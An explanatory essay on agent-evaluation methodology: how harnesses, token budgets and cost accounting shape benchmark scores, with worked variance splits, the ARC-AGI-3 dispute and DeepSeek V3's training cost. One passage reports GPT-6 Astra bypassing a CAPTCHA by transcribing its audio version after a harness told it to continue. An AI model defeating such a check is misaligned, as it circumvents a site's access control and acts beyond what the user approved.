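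The most serious weakness of a rule about harnesses is that it won't catch a company that prepares for a benchmark through training data instead. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no direct evidence that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, which would be consistent with training on puzzles like ARC-AGI-3's. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results didn't rule out a broad gain in reasoning, and Ning later agreed that there had been some broader gain. Neither argument settles whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 for the format.

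ARC Prize's paper counts both training on lookalike games and benchmark-specific harnesses as overfitting, and predicts that the best harness ideas will end up inside the companies' models. What falls inside a boundary drawn around "the model" therefore changes over time, even though the name stays the same.

### Who gains from which boundary

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness's shared, minimal interface lets it compare companies, and that a true AGI should be able to manage its own notes. It also has a stake in the outcome, because its reputation rests on tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, and a sparse harness keeps such a test hard for longer. It takes donations from AI companies whose models it tests, although its policy denies donors any influence and requires staff with a financial interest to withdraw from decisions. In its favour, it published the Adapter results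 in full beside those from its own harness.

OpenAI argues that the official harness discarded something OpenAI's models were trained to use, so the low scores misrepresented how those models work in practice. The evidence supports this, but OpenAI also sells the models, and its recommendations lead people towards its own products. It advises people comparing models to rely on tests that use its preferred settings, and the playbook suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Competitors' models may not perform at their best in a harness that OpenAI designed around its own.

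The two organisations mostly disagree about which claim to test. The Standard harness suits a controlled comparison, while the Adapter is closer to strong elicitation and to what a customer will get. OpenAI's playbook already includes a rule that comparisons of scores from differently optimised setups need to be labelled as comparisons of whole systems. Following that rule would have prevented the confusion in the headlines.

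### Three tests for admitting a component

The ARC-AGI-3 dispute suggests three tests for deciding whether a component belongs inside the system boundary. All three depend on the claim being made, so the same component can pass for one claim and fail for another.

If the claim is about general ability, the system boundary should exclude anything built for the task, including training data as well as software. When a developer won't describe its training, a tester can look for the same gain on unfamiliar tasks, as Ning did. If the claim is only that some system can do the task, a harness built for it is legitimate. TNW reports that Nvidia built one with which Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. This is evidence of what someone can do with Opus 5, and it should matter to an evaluator worried about misuse, because an attacker can build harnesses too. ARC Prize keeps a separate community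 leaderboard for such systems and also admits them to its competition. Faisal reports that the competition's ARC-AGI-3 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

One test is whether the people the claim concerns can get the features used to produce the score. The features in the Adapter are documented and open to any developer who pays for OpenAI's API, and people who use ChatGPT or Codex already have them. A developer whose software still calls OpenAI's older Chat Completions API may not have them, and for that developer the 99.9% is the score of a product they aren't yet using. A comparison between companies has to apply the test to both sides, so if one model gets its maker's memory features, the other should get the nearest equivalent.

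One test is whether the report gives the component's cost. A component can raise a score by making the system think longer or try more often, which looks like greater skill if the cost is left out. ARC Prize's table includes cost and shows that Astra scored higher on the Adapter while costing less. OpenAI's July post passes only in part, because it reports the saving in output but not the total cost in dollars.

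## Measure how much of an agent's score comes from its harness

An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and acting again until the task is done. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness, the software around that loop, raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning setting. On tests of programming, office work and web research, researchers have measured harness effects ranging from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. They disagree about whether the harness or the model matters more, and much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses they chose to compare.

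### What the harness does during a run

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step how a harness runs a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. At each turn, the harness builds a prompt from the task, its standing instructions, the list of tools and the record so far. The model replies with text, and the harness checks whether it is a final answer, a tool request or something malformed. The harness then runs any requested tool, passes back the result or the error, shortens the record when it grows too long, and ends the run after some number of steps. The model receives only what the harness puts in the prompt, and it can act only through the tools on the list.

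A small choice at any of these steps can decide whether an agent passes a task. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) ran five models in four harnesses that accept any company's model: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and its script left the image editor waiting for input that would never come. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored 0. openJiuwen cut the command off after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. Kimi then found its mistake, checked the picture and scored 1, within 11 minutes. The PI run doesn't show that Kimi can't recover from such an error, because PI never reported the error to it.

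Parsing and stopping rules also affect the score. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating an identical failing action. It ended 55 runs this way in the experiment, and in 48 of them Kimi was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. openJiuwen has separate commands for writing and editing, and with those Kimi avoided the loop.

A harness's rule about when to continue can also raise a score in ways the user may not want. On a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to solve it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of 0. openJiuwen twice sent a stock message telling the model to continue, and the model installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the check and scored 1.

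Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested context and tools separately with a harness whose parts they could switch off. They set the input limit low enough for summaries of earlier turns to matter. Without those summaries, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs of hospital browser tasks, and its score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. When they hid the tools behind a search function, the models found the right tool but then called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. In clinical calculation tasks, Qwen used three times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for the same score.

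### One harness for every model, or a grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. An evaluator can run every model in one named harness, which gives a ranking that holds for that harness. Or the evaluator can run every model in every harness and report how much scores vary across models and across harnesses, and how often the ranking reverses. The second design needs at least two models and two harnesses. Running each model in a different harness fits neither design, because nobody can tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference in scores.

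In both designs, the tasks, computing environment and scoring should stay the same. Whether to fix time and step limits is less clear. Zhang and colleagues hold stopping rules constant, while Wang and colleagues set an overall deadline but otherwise treat each harness's stopping rule as part of the comparison. Both choices are defensible, but they draw the boundary of the harness in different places, so the resulting harness effects are not quite the same quantity.

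The company that hosts the model also needs to stay the same. In a newsletter on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports that some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies from open models. The developer MiniMax found that scores on one benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common standard one. If a grid uses different hosts for different harnesses, such faults would look like harness effects. Li and colleagues avoided this by sending all requests for a model to its developer's own service.

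### Splitting the variance into three terms

Once the grid is full, Zhang and colleagues split the variance of the scores into three terms. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

- Model term = variance of the models' average scores, each taken over all harnesses.
- Harness term = variance of the harnesses' average scores, each taken over all models.
- Interaction term = the rest. It is large when a harness helps some models much more than others.

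The three terms add up exactly to the total variance. Four scores quoted from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs models in several harnesses, serve as an example. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix real software bugs. SWE-Agent is a harness built for that kind of work, and HAL Generalist is a general-purpose one.

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
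|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The model averages are 11 points above and below the overall average of 40, so the model term is 11², or 121. The harness averages are 17 points above and below it, so the harness term is 17², or 289. The interaction measures how far the scores differ from predictions made by adding the two effects to the overall average. For Claude in SWE-Agent, the prediction is 40 + 11 + 17 = 68, which matches its score. The other three predictions also match, so the interaction is 0. The harness accounts for 289 of the total 410, or 70%.

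The harness term is more than twice the model term, but the ranking is the same in both harnesses, and Claude leads by 22 points in each. A harness that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect comparisons between models, so only the interaction between model and harness can reverse a ranking.

These four cells are weak evidence, however, and not a fair sample, because Zhang and colleagues quoted the scores as examples of large gaps. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points from the choice of tasks alone. An interaction of exactly zero is therefore partly luck. Zhang and colleagues also mention a third model, o4-mini, which lost nearly 48 points between the same two harnesses, while the other two models lost 34 each. Including it would raise the harness term to about 374 and the interaction to about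 11. The existing data can't extend the grid much further, because nearly every model ran in just one harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts only 26 pairings of model and harness for the 24 models tested on this benchmark. Two harnesses are also too few to represent harnesses in general, especially when one was designed for the task and the other wasn't.

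A different set of four scores gives nearly the opposite result. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which sets hard problems to solve from a computer's command line, Li and colleagues report these scores:

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 30.2 | 43.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| Average | 53.2 | 45.2 | 49.2 |

Here the model term is 31, the harness term 16 and the interaction 91. Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI, so which model is better at Terminal-Bench 4 depends on the harness. PI sets no time limit on commands, but GPT-6 Astra loses little from this because it sets its own limits on most of them. Li and colleagues scored each task on only one run, and this is the most extreme of the two-model, two-harness comparisons in their grid. But a swing of 38 points, or 24 tasks, is too large to be due to chance alone.

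### The case that the harness matters more

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness often changes scores more than the choice of model. They reason that an agent's recovery from mistakes depends on the harness, because a model keeps no memory between turns except what the harness puts back into its prompt, and it can detect an error only if the harness reports it. A better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that it cannot supply feedback that the harness leaves out.

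Part of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL, which scored from 41.0% to 45.9%. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and one of the quoted findings is that adding Morph's own search tool reversed the order of two models. Because the 9.5-point difference comes from a single model in two harnesses, it shows that a harness can affect a score more than the choice among six top models does, but not that it usually does.

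Other comparisons also show scores varying with the harness. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent and 72–75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on the same benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds GPT-5 at 33.9% in one harness and 49.6% in another on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. But different teams submitted those entries, with different budgets and amounts of tuning, so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature of the harness.

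Zhang and colleagues therefore tested every combination of three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination and a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness kept the full record of the run and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness summarised old steps, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after failures. The full harness also had the model check its own work, detected repeated actions and allowed a return to an earlier state.

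| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The published headline figure is 7.8, the ratio of average harness variance to average model variance. Wang and colleagues proved that both averages contain the interaction, so the ratio doesn't compare the harness term with the model term. Splitting the table as above gives a model term of 0.6, an interaction of 1.8 (three times the model term) and a harness term of 16.7 (about 30 times the model term).

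The result depends a good deal on the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, so the model term was likely to be small. The minimal harness is deliberately poor, and without it their ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. They count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of those depend on a half-point lead, which is one solved task in one of the two runs. They acknowledge that the 7.8 ratio isn't universal.

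Zhang and colleagues also say what would refute their claim: a grid of comparable models on long tasks in which model variance is larger than harness variance. The requirement that models be "comparable" weakens this test, because the more tightly an evaluator restricts the models to those with similar scores, the smaller the model variance must be, regardless of the harnesses. They admit that they have no test of comparability free of harness effects, since the leaderboard scores used to match the models also came from harnesses. Still, people choosing between agents are usually choosing among a few leading models with similar scores, so the restriction fits their situation.

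### Studies that find less

To check whether its plain harnesses were lowering models' scores, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing the result. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness that generates several possible actions and runs the highest-rated one. METR then compared each model's time horizon, a measure based on how long people need for the tasks a model can do, across the two harnesses. When METR randomly resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

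METR quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code, and the measured horizon barely changed. METR acknowledges that its software for running Claude Code and Codex was rough. Both products are also better suited to work that a person checks in on. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With the model held fixed, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and the intervals for all but the largest gap included zero. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. An evaluator who looked only at pass rates would have called the harnesses roughly equal, although one could cost far more to use than another. The small gaps in pass rate are also uncertain. A gap of 8 points on 50 tasks is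 four tasks, so this design couldn't rule out a harness effect of several points.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tests agents on long AI research tasks under three harness settings. The ranking of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code was the same in all three. Each model's best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between settings. The average of three attempts changed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so in these tests the harness mainly affected how consistently a model reached its best score.

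The largest study, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in both a shared harness and its developer's own. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, it found that the models' effects spanned 45 points and the harnesses' effects 9, a ratio of about 5 to 1. But a wider range of models produces a larger model effect, and these ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano. The study also ran Codex only with GPT models and Claude Code only with Claude models, so it is hard to separate the advantage of a harness from a good fit between a company's harness and its models.

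A controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, falls between the two camps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) fixed his hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. GPT-5.5's score varied between harnesses by only 4 points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one. Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points on the harder level, from 56% to 84%. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a bug in how Anthropic's service reported web-fetch errors, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Excluding them could exaggerate the gap, because the bug affected runs that fetched web pages, and those runs may have involved the harder questions.

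On the harder level, the strongest Claude model depended on the harness as much as the weakest did, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend on it less. The lowest-scoring harness for Opus was the only one with a different set of tools. The two harnesses that shared a set of tools had nearly the same estimated effect on Opus, so the 28 points may have more to do with tools than with how the loop plans and checks its work.

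The shares of variance in five grids show how much depends on selection. All the percentages except those of Wang and colleagues come from applying the split above to the published scores.

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 2 models × 2 harnesses | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI | 22% | 11% | 66% |
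| Li and colleagues, all 5 models × 4 harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 5 × 5 (the other 18% is variation between runs) | 58% | 12% | 12% |

The third and fourth rows use the same benchmark, and the fourth includes the four runs from the third. The model's share rises from 22% to 88% because the full grid includes both DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved between two and six of the 63 tasks in any harness, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved at least 31. Wang and colleagues also found that the result depended on which models were included, in memory tasks over long patient records. Harness variance was 0.64 times model variance across all five of their models, but 1.45 times across the three in their main table.

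The percentage of an agent's score that comes from its harness can be given only for a stated set of models, harnesses and tasks. A reader choosing between two agents will learn more from differences in points. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, ran ten models in five harnesses with two sets of tools. The gap between a model's best and worst harness had a median of 8.6 points, and it exceeded 5 points in 17 of 20 cases. When models are tested in different harnesses, the harnesses alone could easily produce a lead of a few points.

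### When a ranking survives a change of harness

Hardy and colleagues asked which conclusions the existing data can support. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that treats tasks and harnesses much as an exam board treats questions and examiners. Reliability, in their sense, is a number from 0 to 1:

reliability = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance of errors that can change the ranking)

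If a claim is about a whole system, a good fit between its model and its harness counts as a real difference between systems, because it is part of what the buyer gets. It counts as error if the claim is about the model alone, because it would disappear in another harness. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models calculated from the same runs.

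For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the errors are:

- variation in which tasks suit which models ÷ number of tasks
- interaction between models and harnesses ÷ number of harnesses
- leftover variation ÷ (number of tasks × number of harnesses)

The harness term is missing from this list because, as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 example showed, an equal loss for every model leaves their order unchanged. A longer test often won't help, because adding tasks shrinks the first and last items in the formula but not the interaction. Suppose the interaction is as large as the real variance between models. With one harness, reliability can't rise above 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, however many tasks are added. With four harnesses, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + ¼), or 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings on these benchmarks by at most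 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

They also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models. Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852, and lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151. The 95% interval for the lowest figure is wide, from 0.004 to 0.577, because the leaderboard used only two or three harnesses on each benchmark. The individual values are rough, but the large gap between reliability for systems and for models is more certain.

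A ranking is therefore likely to hold when the models are far apart and the harnesses affect them similarly. It can easily change when the models are close, as they most often are in developers' announcements. For claims about agent work in general, adding variety helps more than adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks should raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

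### When to report a model and when a system

A score describes the model and harness together unless the evaluator has done extra work to isolate the model's contribution, so the safest label names both. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCodex*, a Japanese-language comparison page, lists Claude Code with Opus 5 at one reasoning setting against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at another, treating each combination as a single product. This is the right format for a buyer. Epoch AI, in advice close to OpenAI's playbook, recommends using leading products to judge the frontier and one standard harness to compare models.

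A developer's own harness doesn't always show its model at its best. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and that Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who wants the strongest result has to try several harnesses, and should report how many, because the best of six scores will tend to be higher than a single score even if all six harnesses are equally good.

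Ranking models in one fixed harness is enough for a team that will keep its harness and wants to know which model to put in it. The result should then be reported as "model A beat model B in this harness". To claim that model A is better across harnesses, the evaluator needs to test both models in several competent harnesses, including some that none of the competing companies built, and find that the gap between the models is large compared with how much it varies from harness to harness. If the ranking reverses in any harness, the evaluator should report which one.

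The number of runs that ended without an answer belongs next to the score. In nine of ten comparisons by Wang and colleagues, harnesses differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were on questions that every harness had answered. A model that runs out of time in one harness and answers wrongly in another may get the same score in both, but the remedy is different. (For safety tests the size of the harness effect is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

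A fixed harness can also hide the differences between models altogether by doing the difficult part of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this in ComtradeBench, which tests whether an agent can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a simple script without a model scored 96.8. The scoring was also flawed, because it checked the form of the submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

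Correcting the scoring while keeping the harness left all the models tied. When the models had to make the decisions the harness had been making, and the grader compared their records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models. An evaluator can check for the same problem before running any model by listing the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test and crossing out those the harness makes. Another easy check is to run the harness with a script in place of the model. If the script scores almost as well as the best model, the benchmark mostly measures the harness.

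## Count the running cost, the training cost and the energy

A system's score depends on its harness and on the limits set on each run. Every test of an agent stops after a set number of tokens, attempts, hours or dollars, and a run that hasn't succeeded by then counts as a failure. Cost and energy figures similarly depend on which inputs they include. "$5.6 million to train" and "0.24 watt-hours per prompt" are each accurate for one set of inputs, but people have used both to make claims the figures can't support.

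### The budget behind a score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model has to break into. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's playbook. The playbook doesn't specify whether that is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A starting score of 30% would rise to about 48% in the first case and 89% in the second. In both cases, results at the smaller budget considerably understated what the models could do.

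OpenAI's advice to report a still-rising score as a lower bound follows from the usual way of scoring such tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a success from the moment it first submits a correct answer. Extra tokens can't undo that success, so the curve of score against token budget never falls. A score taken while the curve is still rising is good evidence that the system can do at least that much, but poor evidence that it can't do more, which is often what a safety evaluator wants to know.

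But the argument depends on the scoring rule. A user who can't recognise the right answer has to take whichever one the system settles on. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Models there often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so extra budget can lower a score when only the last answer counts.

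Their runs also allowed up to 999 submissions per task, and in half of them the harness told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Giving the feedback requires knowing the correct answers, so a score obtained with it depends on a resource that most users don't have.

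Test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering, helps far more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget evaluators usually allow with a larger one. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
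|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens produced only a small raw gain on TerminalBench, but the experiment extended the token budget by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when it ended. There is much stronger evidence that scores have levelled off on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

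Even a flat curve applies only to the setup tested. McFadyen and colleagues treat their weak gains as specific to their protocol, and other tools or other ways of using the tokens might change the result.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is progressing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model in these tests finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models complete 80% of cyber tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours. Across the past year's models, the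 upward trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### What o3's last twelve points cost

An older result shows that two scores from one model can have very different running costs. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was tested on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the puzzle benchmarks that led to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results on the same 100 semi-private tasks. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times the compute.

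| Samples per task | Score | Tokens, all tasks | Cost per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The extra 11.8 points cost about $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per point. The test had 100 tasks, so each additional task solved also cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. Only the cheaper run fell under the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard. Both scores are genuine. The higher one showed that performance on new puzzles kept improving with more compute, at least up to that level, while the lower one was closer to what a customer might have paid for.

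The token counts are more reliable than the dollar amounts. ARC Prize has revised the dollar amounts twice, first using OpenAI's prices for o1-pro and then for o3-pro ($80 per million tokens). The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested has no market price because OpenAI later released a different version.

Readers cannot infer cost from token counts alone. The expensive o3 run used about 57 million tokens per task and cost $4,560. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of those runs probably stopped well short of the limit. Much of an agent's token count also usually comes from rereading its own earlier work, and providers charge much less for those tokens. A report should therefore give both the token count and the cost, and state whether the count includes everything the model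 read or only what it wrote.

### Expected cost per success

Someone who can try again after a failure may care less about the success rate than about the average cost of one success. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and let *N* be the expected number of attempts needed. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves the person where they started. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *N*, which gives *N* = 1 ÷ *p*. Multiplying by the cost of each attempt gives:

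expected cost per success = (attempt cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure but leaves out the cost of checking whether the answer is right. Its attempt cost covers the tokens and any extra charges, such as fees for outside services. Leaving out the checking cost can reverse a comparison, as in this example with two invented systems.

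| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $10 | $150 |
| Success rate | 10% | 75% |
| Expected attempts per success | 10 | 1.33 |
| Cost per success, with free checking | $100 | $200 |
| Cost per success, with $40 of checking per attempt | $500 | about $253 |

When checking is free, A costs half as much as B, although it fails nine times out of ten. If each attempt costs $40 to check, A's ten attempts add $400 and B's 1.33 attempts add about $53, which makes B cheaper. The two cost the same when checking costs about $11.54 per attempt. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the system boundary includes the checker.

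The cost of checking results varies widely between tasks. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked without paying anyone to check, but a company that asks for a legal opinion may have to pay a lawyer to read every draft. A low success rate can therefore be reassuring in office work but alarming in computer security. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the expected cost per successful solve where they can, because an attack that seldom works may still be cheap enough to repeat.

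The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same problem often aren't. A system that misreads a question may misread it every time. Suppose A always solves the same one task in ten and never solves the other nine. It still costs $100 per solved task across the whole set, but retrying the failed tasks won't help. Retrying would be well worth it for a system with a 10% chance on each task, but an average success rate of 10% doesn't show which kind of system A is.

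Erol and colleagues partly solve this problem by calculating the cost of a correct answer separately for each question. If a model never answers a question correctly, that cost is infinite, so they substitute the price of a human expert wherever the expert would be cheaper. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the average cost including this fallback was $14.01 for GPT-4o and $2.03 for o3-mini. These models are old, but the method still works, and it measures the cost of people and AI in the same unit. METR (2026) points out that comparing what an agent spends with what a human spends requires a common unit, such as dollars.

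Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops each run. AISI and the security company Irregular calculate it by dividing the cost of all test attempts by the number of successes. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success may be much smaller than the one that reveals the most capability. AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and about 167 million at the larger one. A buyer might prefer many short attempts if a short attempt can solve the task. An evaluator looking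 for dangerous abilities also needs long attempts, because about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In one real case, a model found a five-step chain by which an ordinary user of a computer system could reach other users' data. AISI reports token costs of under £150 for the run that found it and under £1,000 for the whole project, which compared several models. The lower figure is a fair estimate for somebody who already knows which model to use and where to point it, but anyone else should expect a bill closer to the higher one. Both figures exclude the engineers' time.

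### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones, and reported a training cost of under $6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this cost from the number of GPU-hours used. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics chip (GPU), in this case Nvidia's H800.

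| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the training cost is what renting the chips for those hours would have cost, not what the company paid for the hardware. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost about $8.4 million.

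Directly after the total, DeepSeek states its system boundary clearly. It says the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a version of the model with one part changed or removed to see what that part contributes. The table also has no line for salaries, acquiring the data, or making the DeepSeek R1-series model whose output V3 learned from during post-training.

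The number of GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general formulas that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of the reported total. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computation. GPU-hours are therefore safer than dollars for comparing training runs, although an hour isn't exactly equivalent across chip types.

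DeepSeek's figure for training V3 supports a strong claim about efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and was trained on superior chips. Both figures describe the training of a finished model, and V3 needed about an eleventh as many hours. The $5.6 million is also a reasonable estimate of what a team would pay to rent GPUs and repeat the run, if it already had DeepSeek's recipe, data and skill and made no expensive mistakes.

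The figure doesn't show that DeepSeek developed V3 for $5.6 million, or that a newcomer could. Some comparisons that use it are also doubtful. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats an estimate that the cost was a fiftieth of that of comparable models, which would mean they cost about $280 million. If V3 used an eleventh of Llama's GPU-hours, Llama would have cost only about $61 million at the same rental price. The fiftyfold ratio means little unless both costs cover only the final training run.

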